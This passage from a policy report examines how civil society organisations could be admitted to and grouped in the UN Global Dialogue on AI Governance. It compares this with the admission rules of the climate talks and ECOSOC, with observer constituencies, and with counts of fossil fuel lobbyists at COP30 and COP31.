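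The drafts also differed over what governments would negotiate. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an early plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious, and governments ended up with something weaker.

| Text | What governments would negotiate | Role for outside organisations in that text |
|---|---|---|
| First revision, 15 May 2025 | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt, when the Dialogue meets in New York | None in CADE's account |
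| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI in the Global Digital Compact review | None stated |
| Third revision, 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance | None stated |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration on common understandings | They could endorse it |
| Final resolution, 26 August | Common understandings, with no declaration | Co-Chairs take their contributions into account |

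Chan Valverde (2025), one of the two diplomats leading the talks, circulated the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning the text would pass unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The wording changed again before August, so a government presumably objected.

Civil society lost little when the offer of endorsement disappeared, because endorsement only lets an organisation sign a finished declaration or refuse to. The final wording is vaguer, but it concerns the period when governments can still change the text.

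Outside organisations had few formal chances to comment on any of this. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 negotiating or consultation sessions for governments between January and June 2025. For everyone else it lists one consultation, in February, and one information session, on 2 April. The Plenary on AI appeared in the text six weeks after that session and was removed three weeks later. An accredited observer might have asked the governments that wanted it removed for their reasons, but could not have kept it in the text.

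### Does a discussion forum need observers?

The United Nations describes the Dialogue as "not a negotiating forum", a deliberate choice meant to let every country take part on an equal footing. On that description, observer status seems like the wrong tool, because it lets people watch others make decisions and nobody made any in Geneva. People from civil society gave speeches and co-chaired discussions alongside governments, so making them observers would have reduced their role. Accreditation would also create a queue of applicants and disputes over who qualifies.

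I find this persuasive for the two-day session, but speaking time is scarce even in a discussion, and somebody has to choose the topics. The summary also matters later, because the 2027 Co-Chairs must take it into account when they look for common understandings. In Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 32 organisations asked the first Co-Chairs to set aside at least half the time for people from outside government, and to appoint a civil society liaison who could help with the summary. Both ideas would make a discussion fairer without requiring anyone to hold a permanent status.

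Accreditation becomes more useful when governments negotiate a text. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with annexes that governments would negotiate, including a common way to test the most advanced models. Global Partners Digital took nearly the opposite view in 2025 and urged governments to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes". The Dialogue may be open to civil society partly because its outcomes have so little effect. If governments were negotiating a testing regime, they would probably close more meetings to observers, so observer rights would be harder to get even though they would be more useful.

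The Dialogue could keep simple registration for the discussion and require accreditation only for consultations in which governments agree on wording. Most people who want to hear the speeches would then not need to apply for accreditation.

### The consultations for the New York Dialogue

The consultations under paragraph 8 will test whether governments give outside organisations access to talks on a text that governments care about. Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, both ambassadors to the UN, will run them. Neither appears to have said publicly, since their appointment in October 2026, how outside organisations will take part. The UN web page that introduces them, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes a yearly meeting of governments with companies, academia and civil society, but gives no arrangements for the consultations.

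Paragraph 8 prescribes no format, so Williams and Cha could publish each draft and invite comments, hold a hearing before governments meet, let a limited number of organisations sit in, or take up the proposal for a liaison. The 32 organisations cited the informal sounding board from the UN's 20-year review of its information society summit as one precedent. They also asked for background documents at least seven working days in advance. A week to read a draft would make it much easier for a small organisation to comment.

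Rights groups have a particular reason to want to see the drafts. The first Co-Chairs listed human rights as an area of convergence, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements to the first Dialogue from Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. According to the post, universal access to AI technology is the theme on which governments could actually make commitments. Governments looking for easy agreement might therefore leave human rights out or reduce them to a phrase, and if the drafts stay private, campaigners will find out too late to object.

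The Co-Chairs cannot create a permanent status, but they can show that governments can negotiate with outsiders present, or at least reading the drafts. The General Assembly could then copy the procedure. The Center on International Cooperation expects their work to set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes.

### Decisions in 2027 and after

The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. The meeting cannot adopt an admission rule, but the Co-Chairs could record a proposal for one in their summary, and governments could support it in their common understandings. The resolution gives governments until the review of the Compact, rather than May, to finish those understandings. The first Co-Chairs took two months to publish their summary. At that pace, the next one would appear in early July, leaving governments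 about two months to study it before September.

For the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June, the Swiss government could publish its criteria for choosing civil society participants, or let the groups choose who fills a fixed number of places. It could also ask the Emirati government to keep the arrangement in 2028. Governments could add a sentence on permanent participation rules to any declaration they negotiate, though later hosts could ignore it. The summit may be more useful for lobbying, since it will bring together ministers whose governments will take part in the September review.

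The most important opportunity to set an admission rule is the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation dates to September 2027. The General Assembly could then write the rule into the Dialogue's terms of reference, choose an office to apply it and pay for the staff. It has set terms for outside participation in a regular forum before, in resolution 67/290 on the UN's High-level Political Forum on sustainable development. The 32 organisations cite that resolution as a precedent for giving civil society speaking opportunities and side events.

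Getting enough governments to agree will be difficult. Global Partners Digital reported that in the 2025 negotiations the Group of 77 and China insisted on the primacy of member states and left little room for others. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, and if it wants consensus again, the bloc's opposition would be enough to stop an admission rule. The bloc also wanted more support for developing countries, so it might accept a rule that came with travel funding for organisations from those countries. If governments cannot agree in September, they could ask the Secretary-General to propose a rule for the following year.

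A global treaty on AI would offer the firmest basis for observer status, but governments have set no date for one. They could include a clause on admitting observers from the start, as they did in the climate convention, and the treaty's conference and secretariat could apply it. Civil society would need access well before the treaty took effect, because governments would decide during the negotiations whether to include that clause.

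## Deciding which organisations to admit

If the General Assembly writes an admission rule for the Global Dialogue in 2027, it will have to decide what an organisation must prove and which governments, if any, can keep it out. The climate convention makes it hard for a foreign government to exclude a critic. But its admission process is very slow and relies on documents that the applicant's own government issues.

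### What applicants to the climate talks must prove

Article 7.6 of the convention lets the COP admit any body "qualified in matters covered by the Convention". In practice the secretariat applies three main criteria: competence in those matters, independent legal personality and non-profit status (UNFCCC, 2021). An organisation has independent legal personality if it exists in law separately from its founders or parent body, so it can sign contracts and own property in its own name.

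Applicants upload their statutes, a certificate of registration, proof of non-profit status and a financial statement for the latest accounting year. The UNFCCC's admission guidance also requires a letter from the head of the organisation and the names of everyone who funded it in the past two years. The secretariat keeps these names confidential. If the papers are not in one of the UN's six official languages, the applicant must pay for certified translations. A new organisation has to complete a full accounting year before it can apply.

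The guidance excludes individuals, companies, political parties and local governments, although a city can attend through a network such as C40. National branches of a larger organisation normally have to use the parent's observer status.

The certificate of registration must come from a government authority in the country where the organisation has its headquarters. This applies even where the law lets NGOs operate without registering, according to the UNFCCC's page on observer status. A government that refuses to register its critics can therefore keep them out of the climate talks without having to object to them there.

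To show competence, applicants send evidence of work on climate change from the past 12 months. If an organisation's statutes don't mention climate change, it can submit a strategy that its board has adopted. An official can check most of this paperwork without judging the quality of the applicant's research or whether its politics are acceptable.

### Why one government cannot veto a critic

The secretariat sends the names of eligible organisations to the Bureau, which passes them to the COP along with any concerns its members have raised. Under Article 7.6, an organisation "may be so admitted unless at least one third of the Parties present object".

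Keeping an organisation out would take 66 objections if all 198 Parties were present, and 50 if 150 were. A government that wants to exclude a group that has embarrassed it must therefore persuade dozens of others to object, many of which will have no quarrel with the group. The applicant doesn't need majority support, because governments that stay silent count in its favour.

The threshold is in the treaty, so it applies even though the Parties take most other decisions by consensus. If admission also needed consensus, one government could hold up the whole list.

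A large bloc could still reach the one-third threshold. Nobody knows how the rule would work in a real dispute, since the COP has never refused an organisation that the secretariat recommended. The list for COP30, the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, was broad. UNFCCC's *Admission of observers* (2025) includes Anti-Slavery International, the University of Chicago and the Gulf Petrochemical & Chemicals Association. The Gulf association could apply because trade associations are non-profit even when their members are not.

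### A queue of 1,250 applications

The secretariat assessed 354 applications in time for COP30, and the COP admitted 125 of them, according to UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026). This brought the total to 4,081 admitted organisations by the end of 2025. About 1,250 applications were waiting in March 2026. At 354 a year, the secretariat would need about three and a half years to clear them, even if nobody else applied.

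Some applicants wait six or seven years, perhaps partly because the secretariat does not work strictly in date order. In line with guidance from governments, it may give priority to applicants from underrepresented regions and from the region that will host the next COP, which pushes other applications back. More than 50 of the 125 organisations on the main COP30 list were Brazilian. The policy helped to change who attended. In Belém, people from Latin America and the Caribbean made up about 43 per cent of observers, and Western participants made up 37 per cent.

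Organisations that applied by 31 August used to be considered for admission at the following year's COP, so they knew roughly when to expect a decision. The secretariat ended this arrangement after COP28, citing its budget and the need to protect the quality of its assessments (UNFCCC, *Changed timeline for the assessment of applications from organizations for admission*, 2023).

The number of observers has grown much faster than the staff who deal with them. According to a UNFCCC secretariat background note from about 2022, admitting the first 1,000 organisations took 14 years, reaching 2,000 took eight more, and reaching 3,000 took only another four. In February 2022, the observer team had two staff on core funding, one in a professional grade, and was recruiting two more with supplementary funding.

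An AI forum could face the same problem in its first year. More than 1,000 organisations other than governments attended the first Global Dialogue. If they all applied for admission at once, and the Dialogue's secretariat worked at the climate secretariat's pace, the last would wait nearly three years for an answer.

Many of the organisations checked would seldom attend. The UNFCCC, citing a 2020 article by Hanegraaff, Vergauwen and Beyers, reports that about 65 per cent of admitted observer organisations attend only one session and over 75 per cent attend no more than two. In a background note, the secretariat asks whether organisations should have to reapply every five years. This would remove inactive organisations from the list, but with 4,081 organisations it would also create about 800 renewals a year, more than twice the number of applications the secretariat assessed for COP30. To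 keep that workload manageable, renewal would have to involve little more than a click to confirm interest.

### Three other admission rules

The UN's most general form of accreditation is consultative status with its Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 governments. Under ECOSOC resolution 1996/31, an organisation must normally have existed for at least two years. It applies to the 19-government Committee on NGOs, which makes a recommendation to ECOSOC. The status has no fixed end date and gives access to many UN meetings, though most holders must report on their work every four years. Figures from the UNFCCC's comparison of its own list with ECOSOC's imply that ECOSOC has accredited up to about 6,800 organisations. The UNFCCC does not accept ECOSOC status in place of its own accreditation.

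ECOSOC's procedure lets a single government delay an application for years. Any member of its NGO committee can ask an applicant a question, and the committee then usually defers the application to a later session, when a member can ask another. India used this method against the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination. The group waited about 15 years, until ECOSOC overrode the committee in a vote in December 2022. The Committee to Protect Journalists waited about four years before the NGO committee voted against it in May 2016, and ECOSOC reversed that decision two months later. An applicant can therefore get past a hostile committee, but only if friendly governments are willing to force a vote in ECOSOC.

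The non-objection procedure is much faster. Organisers send member states a list of applicants, and each organisation is admitted unless a state objects before the deadline. Governments used it for the UN working group on the security of information and communications technologies, which met from 2021 to 2025 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. Organisations with relevant ECOSOC status could attend by notifying the secretariat, and the rest had to go through the non-objection procedure.

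In 2022 Russia objected to more than two dozen organisations. They included the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva charity that helps victims of cyberattacks, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies. Ukraine objected to several Russian organisations. States did not have to give reasons for their objections. The excluded groups could take part in the chair's informal meetings for outsiders, but not in the formal sessions.

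Governments could use the same tactic in AI governance. A group that documents how police use facial recognition is bound to annoy the governments that bought the systems, and under this procedure any one of them could quickly exclude it.

The Global Dialogue uses open registration, with no vote by governments. This protects a group from a veto by a foreign government, but it leaves the group dependent on the organisers' judgement. A government could also privately pressure the organisers, and the group would be unlikely to find out.

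| Rule | Speed | Predictability | Who can keep a critic out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC admission | Several years | Clear criteria and lasting status, but no date for an answer | A third of the Parties present, or a home government that withholds papers |
| ECOSOC status | Months for some applicants, over a decade for others | Lasting status, but no limit on questions | One committee member can delay; ECOSOC can overrule the committee |
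| Non-objection procedure | Usually weeks | A firm deadline, but applicants may never learn why they failed | Any member state |
| Open registration | Weeks | A new decision for every session | The organisers |

The one-third rule protects critics best. Climate admission is slow because of document checks, so an AI forum could adopt the rule without accepting a six-year wait. In the General Assembly, which has 193 members, 65 governments would have to object to keep an organisation out. The forum could also accept ECOSOC or UNFCCC status as proof that an organisation is a genuine non-profit, and check only its work on AI. This would favour older organisations but shorten the queue for newer ones. Organisations still waiting could attend by registration, as they do now.

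### Hard cases in AI

The climate criteria set no minimum size, so a two-person group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour would not be too small to apply. Its legal form might be a problem. If the two researchers work as a project of a larger charity that handles their money and contracts, they have no legal personality of their own and would have to attend under the charity's name. If they founded their own non-profit last spring, they would need to complete an accounting year before applying, and ECOSOC would normally make them wait two years. At the Global Dialogue, one of them could sign the other's nomination letter. Registration is the only one of these routes that works reliably for this field, because a group can form, publish an important result and dissolve within three years.

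A collective of data labellers, who sort and tag the material used to train AI systems, may have hundreds of members but no legal registration. Some collectives may avoid registering because they fear losing their contracts. The collective would not qualify under the climate rules, although its members know more than most applicants about how companies train AI. The registration page for the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* doesn't list a certificate of legal registration among the required documents, so the collective could probably get in if the organisers accepted its nomination letter.

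The climate talks can make exceptions to their admission requirements. For COP30, the secretariat could not confirm that 17 Brazilian organisations met all the requirements, but it proposed admitting them for that session only. They included a national confederation of rural workers and a youth cooperative from Belém. The UNFCCC justified this by the need for adequate representation of the host country, and cited earlier cases. An AI forum could offer single-session admission to unregistered groups from any country, perhaps if two admitted organisations knew the group well enough to vouch that it exists and say whom it speaks for.

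University labs face a different obstacle, because the climate secretariat accepts applications only from a university as a whole, signed by its president or rector, with evidence of academic freedom. This keeps one university from collecting several memberships. But a computer science lab with company funding and a law clinic that sues the same companies would share one status, and the university's contact person would decide whom to nominate. The Dialogue accepts a letter from the head of a department, which suits labs better but lets large universities send several delegations. An AI forum that admits whole universities could at least require them to tell all their departments when places are available.

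A group that gets most of its money from an AI company would pass the UNFCCC's admission test if it were legally non-profit and worked on the subject. It would have to name the company in its application, but company funding is not a listed ground for refusal, and the public would not see the donor list. Refusing every such group would be a mistake, because AI companies pay for some useful safety research, and a ban would encourage donors to route money through intermediaries. Admission only establishes that the group may attend. It is a separate decision whether the group should disclose its funding, and another whether it belongs with civil society or with business.

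The main weakness of the climate rule is that it lets a government keep out a group it calls hostile. If a group reported on how its government uses AI to track dissidents, the government would need the help of dozens of others to block the group at the COP, but it could cancel the group's registration before the group applied. The group could move its headquarters abroad and register there, if its staff could leave and a donor would pay. Under the non-objection procedure, moving would not help because the government could still object. Under ECOSOC's rules, the government could delay the application for years by asking questions, if it or an ally sat on the committee.

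When a government has refused or cancelled an organisation's registration for political reasons, an AI forum could accept other evidence, such as a court record, audited accounts or a statement from a UN human rights expert. The secretariat would then have to decide which refusals were political, and governments would resent it. A small independent panel might be better placed to decide this than officials whose budgets depend on those governments.

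No admission rule can protect people once they are home. In Bonn in June 2026, Ann Harrison told negotiators on behalf of environmental organisations that some activists could not attend because their own governments had imprisoned them, for reasons that included activism at the climate talks. She gave the example of Daria Egereva, whose case the Indigenous peoples' constituency had raised (Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, *SB64 Intervention*, 2026). A group facing this risk might prefer to send its evidence through an organisation abroad, without its name appearing on a public list.

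### What should count as competence

In its March 2026 note, the UNFCCC secretariat lists stronger competence-based criteria among the measures it will pursue, so that observers' "goals and activities" stay in line with the objectives and principles of the process. This would change the meaning of competence, because an organisation can know a great deal about climate policy and still oppose the treaty's aims. A test of goals would exclude such an organisation for its opinions.

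There is a serious argument for a stricter admission test. Campaigners such as the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice have asked governments to tighten admission so that polluting industries can't influence the climate talks through non-profit bodies. Governments in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) have already adopted an indicative list of grounds for refusing observer status, and an organisation that meets any one of them is refused, according to the WHO FCTC. Tobacco is an easier case, though, because the treaty aims to reduce the use of the product the industry sells.

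Governments have not agreed on a comparable aim for AI. Some mainly want to spread access to the technology, while others worry more about its dangers. An officer judging whether an applicant's goals fit the forum's objectives might refuse a group that wants to halt work on the most powerful models, because the forum promotes AI for development. Another officer might refuse a group that opposes all regulation. Both groups should be admitted, and a test of goals gives hostile governments a respectable reason to exclude either one.

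Requiring technical expertise would also be a mistake. Applicants who had to show they could evaluate a frontier model would need expensive computing and probably the cooperation of an AI company. The test would admit the two-person safety group and exclude a union whose members lost shifts to a scheduling algorithm. Britain leaned towards this kind of test when it chose guests for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

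It would be better to ask for evidence of recent work on how people build, use or regulate AI, and to accept many kinds of evidence, such as a technical paper, a court case, a survey of workers or a record of complaints about a welfare algorithm. A time limit like the climate secretariat's 12 months makes sense because AI changes so quickly, but two years would be fairer to small groups, which may need more than a year to finish one investigation. An official could check such evidence in an hour. The test would let in some organisations with little to contribute, but that is less harmful than letting officials choose among points of view.

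Refused applicants should also get written reasons and a chance to appeal. The UNFCCC tells applicants the outcome and invites those it rejects to reapply once they meet the criteria, but its guidance describes no appeal. The lack of an appeal may not matter much when the criteria are simple and documentary, but it would matter a great deal if officials began to judge an organisation's goals.

Governments have not clearly endorsed the secretariat's plan. The draft conclusions from the June 2026 session in Bonn do not mention competence criteria (UNFCCC, *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings*, 2026). They note the large number of applications and invite governments and observers to propose solutions by 31 March 2027. The secretariat is then due to prepare an options paper for the June 2027 session, about three months before the General Assembly could write an admission rule for AI.

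## Grouping observers and deciding where companies belong

An AI forum that admitted a thousand organisations could not let each of them speak or sit in on a negotiation. The climate talks sort most of their 4,000 observer organisations into constituencies. This makes the numbers manageable, but it also affects which opinions governments hear. Companies can bypass the constituencies by attending as a government's guests.

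### How the nine constituencies formed and run themselves

Business and environmental groups were the only constituencies while governments were negotiating the climate convention. Local governments followed in 1995, Indigenous peoples in 2001, research organisations in 2003 and trade unions in 2008. Women's and youth groups became full constituencies in 2011, and farmers still had only provisional recognition in May 2022, according to the UNFCCC.

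The UNFCCC's nine observer constituencies match the "Major Groups" the UN recognises in its sustainable development work, a list dating from the 1992 Earth Summit. Using an existing list limits arguments over who deserves recognition, but it leaves out organisations that don't fit any of the nine groups.

Applicants name their constituency on the admission form, and the secretariat passes the names of newly admitted organisations to the focal points. An organisation can join several constituencies if those constituencies agree. Each constituency writes its own rules and picks its own focal points, which have no formal authority over the members. In April 2024 the business constituency had one focal point, the International Chamber of Commerce, while the environmental constituency had two, Climate Action Network and the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice (UNFCCC 2024).

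The secretariat's observer team is tiny, so it also relies on focal points to help decide who gets into crowded meetings. Thousands of people who took no part in a constituency's work during the year come to the COP and expect its focal points to get them tickets.

The constituencies vary widely in size. Environmental groups make up 42.1 per cent of admitted non-governmental organisations, research bodies 24.9 per cent and business associations 12.4 per cent, according to a UNFCCC summary. Indigenous peoples' organisations make up 2.8 per cent and trade unions 0.5 per cent. These shares count organisations, not members, so a union federation with millions of members counts the same as a two-person charity. The constituency system partly corrects for this by giving trade unions their own focal point, however few of them are admitted.

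A large constituency can fail to represent its members' views. At COP26 in 2021, 598 of the 732 environmental organisations belonged to neither of the two networks that act as focal points, according to the UNFCCC's background note. When the secretariat is too busy to distribute tickets for restricted meetings, it gives them to those networks. The networks have a case for this arrangement, since they coordinate the members who work on the talks all year, and many of the 598 probably attended only once. But a small group that disagrees with both networks may find it hard to get into restricted meetings.

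### Four informal groups

The secretariat also recognises four informal groups: faith-based organisations, parliamentarians, organisations that work on education and communication, and a disability caucus. It recognised the first three in 2014. The informal groups get some of the same help as constituencies, such as a daily meeting room at the COP and a chance to address the high-level segment, when ministers and heads of government speak.

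Informal groups lack full constituency status, so they do not get the seat that the secretariat reserves for each of the nine constituencies in negotiation meetings. The UNFCCC's *Observer Organizations*, a discussion paper for its review of observer engagement, asks whether informal groups should have the same access, and how to grant it without increasing the total number of observers.

Parliamentarians are hard to group. Their group includes more than 20 parliamentary networks and organisations, according to GLOBE Legislators' *UNFCCC Focal Point for Parliamentary Group*, and its members may later vote on the laws needed to carry out a climate agreement. They work closely with the local government constituency, which includes regional legislators. An AI forum would also have to decide where to place members of parliament who are drafting AI laws, since they belong neither to civil society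 nor to their government's delegation.

### Speaking for people the COP never admitted

Constituencies increasingly work with organisations that have not been admitted as observers, and they also include individuals with no affiliation. The UNFCCC concedes that this improves their contributions by adding a wider range of voices, but objects that governments then receive the views of people the COP never approved.

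The secretariat also knows of individuals who ask admitted organisations for part of their badge allocation simply to get in, without any connection to the organisations' work. A government reading a name badge may therefore learn little about whom the wearer speaks for.

The rules on written submissions are stricter, at least formally. A constituency cannot file a submission because it is not an admitted organisation, so a member has to submit it from its own account "on behalf of" the rest. Universities have trouble too, because they rarely hold a single view and two of their researchers might want to submit opposing papers.

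In AI governance, constituencies should be allowed to consult outsiders. A workers' constituency that could quote only registered unions would leave out most of the people who label training data. The rules need only require each constituency to publish the names of its admitted members, the outsiders it consulted, and whoever approved each statement. Governments could then decide how much weight to give the statement.

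### A constituency map for AI

The General Assembly could copy the nine Major Groups for the Global Dialogue, but they fit AI badly. Unions, researchers, businesses, women's groups, young people and Indigenous peoples would all have a constituency. So would farmers, though AI affects them no more than it affects nurses or drivers. There would be no constituency for digital rights groups, open-source developers or artists. A system designed for AI might have eight constituencies.

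| Constituency | Who would belong | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Frontier developers, cloud and chip companies, and firms that use AI, all through trade associations | Developers and their customers want different rules |
| Open-source and technical community | Volunteer projects, non-profit software foundations, standards bodies | Companies release open models too |
| Research and safety | Universities, independent model testers, safety research groups | AI companies fund some of the work |
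| Workers and creators | Unions, data workers' collectives, associations of writers and artists | Members' interests can conflict |
| Indigenous peoples | Organisations that Indigenous peoples choose themselves | Few organisations, with little money |
| Rights and affected people | Digital rights, legal aid, disability and welfare groups | Professionals may speak in place of those affected |
| Women and gender | Women's organisations and groups working on online abuse | Much overlap with other constituencies |
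| Youth | Student and youth organisations | Members soon grow too old |

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, would belong in the business group. Under climate-style admission rules, they could attend only through non-profit trade associations. A hospital chain that buys diagnostic software would belong in the same group, but it may want the developer to pay when the software misses a tumour, so an association that collects fees from both is unlikely to say much about liability.

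Open-source developers are harder to place. A volunteer who maintains free software for running models on a laptop has little in common with a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its computing services. The best test is probably who controls the project, so a project belongs with business if a company's managers decide what it releases.

For safety researchers, too, company control is a better test than company funding. A group could join the research constituency if no AI company can appoint its board or approve its publications, and none supplies more than half its income. The 50 per cent limit is arbitrary, and a group that gets 45 per cent of its income from one company might still hesitate to criticise it, so the group should publish how much it receives. A stricter limit would exclude researchers who depend on company grants, including some who find serious faults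 in the companies' models.

Creators and data workers both depend on what AI developers pay for, but they may want opposite things. An illustrator may want to stop companies from training on her drawings, while a data labeller in Nairobi loses work if companies train less. The two groups could share a focal point and take turns to speak. Record companies and publishers often agree with artists about copyright, but they should join the business group because they may also sell the artists' work to AI developers.

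Indigenous peoples should have a separate constituency even if only a dozen organisations join. Many of their claims concern collective rights, such as a community's control over recordings of its language that a company wants as training data. Unrelated organisations should not be able to outvote them on such claims. In *Reclaiming Climate Justice*, a June 2025 statement supported by more than 200 organisations, Climate Action Network and others ask for a differentiated status for Indigenous peoples in the climate talks for a similar reason.

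People subject to automated decisions are the hardest group to organise. A man who loses his disability benefit because software flagged him as a likely fraudster may never learn that software was involved. He has no obvious link to a woman whose job application a different program rejected. Lawyers and rights groups can speak for both, but their priorities may differ from their clients'. The constituency could reserve half of its coordinating posts for people with direct experience of such decisions, and pay them for their time.

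Environmental groups that campaign about data centres and networks of cities that buy AI systems could reasonably ask for a ninth and a tenth constituency. Because no list will satisfy everyone, an AI forum should review its constituencies every few years. This would be easier if the General Assembly let the secretariat keep the list instead of writing it into the resolution.

### What broad and narrow maps do to a minority

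Suppose 400 organisations take part in an AI forum, and ten of them want governments to halt training of the most powerful models. If the forum is divided into four broad constituencies of about 100 members each, all ten would belong to the research constituency. Its focal point would have to write a short statement that all 100 or so members can accept, and would probably drop the call for a halt or reduce it to a remark that some members favour stronger measures.

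Dividing observers into 16 narrow constituencies would have the opposite effect. The ten organisations that want a halt might belong to a safety constituency of 15 and hold a two-thirds majority there. Their demand would become the constituency's official position and take up a sixteenth of the speaking time, although only one organisation in 40 supports it. Governments would never hear from the five safety groups that oppose a halt.

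Companies could also exploit narrowly defined constituencies. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app companies have different businesses, so each group could plausibly ask for its own constituency, which would give business four speakers. A data workers' collective could not afford to coordinate even one constituency. Sixteen constituencies would also need 16 focal points, who would mostly have to find their own funding.

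It is better to make constituencies fairly broad and guarantee their members a way to dissent. For example, any ten members from at least three countries could have the right to add a paragraph, under their own names, to their constituency's written statement. Speaking time is too short to include dissenting views at every session, but the focal point could let dissenters speak in rotation. The environmental constituency at the climate talks, with its two networks, shows that members can disagree openly without splitting into separate constituencies.

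The UNFCCC has asked whether to coordinate observers by the purpose of their visit instead of by affiliation. This could work well for technical questions about AI. If governments were discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities, a temporary group of testers, developers and rights lawyers would be more useful than eight prepared statements. Observers in the climate talks have also complained that relying too much on constituencies for expert and technical work stifles individual organisations. Constituencies should choose speakers and share out scarce seats, but organisations should remain free to submit evidence on their own.

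### The coalitions that already exist

The five civil society coalitions that wrote a joint read-out after the first Global Dialogue already do some of what climate focal points do for their members, since they agreed on common positions across all four of the Dialogue's themes. According to the text that the Global Network Initiative published, the coalitions are MAP-AI, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition.

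Judging by their names, the five coalitions cover digital rights, economic justice, gender and the concerns of poorer countries. None is specifically for workers, creators, Indigenous peoples, young people, safety researchers or open-source developers, although some of these groups may belong to one of the coalitions. No companies are among the signatories.

The read-out doesn't list the coalitions' members, so governments cannot tell how many organisations support it or whether the same ones belong to several coalitions. That omission is acceptable in a campaign document but would not be acceptable for a constituency that received seats from the UN. The five coalitions could become the core of the rights constituency if they published their membership and explained how other organisations could join. Making them the only channel for civil society would favour organisations that had the staff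 to join a coalition in 2026.

### Counting fossil fuel lobbyists

The climate constituencies include business, but many company representatives attend the talks without going through them. In *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025), the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted 1,602 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30 in Belém, about one in every 25 participants. Only Brazil's delegation was larger. The coalition reported that the lobbyists' share of participants was 12 per cent higher than a year earlier.

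The coalition's researchers went through the UNFCCC's provisional list of participants line by line. They also used a script to find people counted in previous years, and fact-checkers then reviewed the results. The coalition defines a lobbyist as anyone who represents an organisation, or belongs to a delegation, that can reasonably be assumed to want to influence policy in the interests of the fossil fuel industry. The researchers looked at both the delegation that gave the person a badge and the affiliation the person had declared.

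This definition covers far more than oil companies. AFP's report, carried by TerraDaily, found Volkswagen and the shipping company Maersk among the employers on the list. The coalition also counted the Danish wind power company Orsted, because it still trades gas, and the French utility EDF, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. It counted the Venice Sustainability Foundation because the oil company Eni is a member. Patrick Galey of Global Witness, one of the analysts, acknowledged that some names might look surprising but said the coalition uses data and public material to identify links to fossil fuels.

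Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) also counts people as fossil fuel lobbyists if they attend with a trade association that lobbies for fossil fuels, even if their own employers do not. The coalition argues in *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) that these people chose a public, official relationship with a lobbying organisation. Trade groups told Grist in 2023 that they were trying to give member companies a voice in complicated negotiations.

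The count can also be too low, because the researchers could not include people who hid their links to the industry. The figure of 1,602 is best read as the number of people with a visible connection to an organisation that lobbies for fossil fuels. It doesn't show how many of them lobbied in Belém or how many succeeded.

For COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, the coalition changed its method and counted organisations that the think tank InfluenceMap had scored as obstructing climate policy or badly out of line with it. It found 103, including 60 from the fossil fuel industry. This total cannot be compared with the 1,602 individuals counted the year before, so it does not show whether the number of lobbyists rose or fell. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) also lists three large technology groups. Amazon, which sent 12 people, had one of the largest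 delegations.

A similar count for AI would be even harder to define. Nearly every large company now uses AI, so a definition as broad as the one used for COP30 could count a bank, a supermarket and a hospital as AI lobbyists. A useful count would separate companies that develop or sell AI from those that only use it, and would report trade associations separately.

### Guests of governments

An organisation must be a non-profit to be admitted to the climate talks as an observer, so ExxonMobil does not qualify. But its chief executive, Darren Woods, attended COP28 in Dubai as part of the host country's delegation, and at least 17 other company representatives attended through trade groups, according to Grist.

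Governments can bring in company staff either by putting them on the official delegation, which gives them access to closed negotiations, or by giving them a "Party overflow" badge, which is for people they nominate beyond their core delegation. Neither route requires admission by the COP, membership of a constituency or a place in the observers' quota. Some countries issue overflow badges without limit, which leaves less room for observers at the venue, according to Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust*.

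Of the people the coalition counted as lobbyists at COP30, 599 had overflow badges and 164 had government badges. If these groups do not overlap, governments brought nearly half of the total. Japan brought 33, Norway 17, and France 22, including the head of TotalEnergies. Stricter rules for the business constituency would not have affected any of the lobbyists whom governments brought.

Most overflow participants have no connection to fossil fuels. The UNFCCC recorded 8,979 overflow participants at COP30, and the 599 that the coalition linked to fossil fuels were about one in 15 of them. Governments also give the badges to scientists, young people and local officials. The total varies widely between COPs. COP28 had 23,774 overflow participants, almost 6,000 more than the total number of observers.

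At COP31, governments again brought many of the company representatives. The coalition found 222 people from its 103 organisations on overflow badges, 31 on official delegations and 45 as guests of the host, Türkiye. Another 203 came through non-governmental organisations. In *COP31*, Gulati (2026) reports a preliminary analysis by Transparency International that found 780 business delegates from EU member states, 98 per cent of them on overflow badges.

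Fossil fuel lobbyists reach COPs by several routes. Dunn, Yu and colleagues analysed side events at COPs from 2003 to 2023 and found that lobbyists got access through business organisations in rich countries and through governments in developing ones. The COP30 figures for France, Japan and Norway show that rich countries' governments also give them access.

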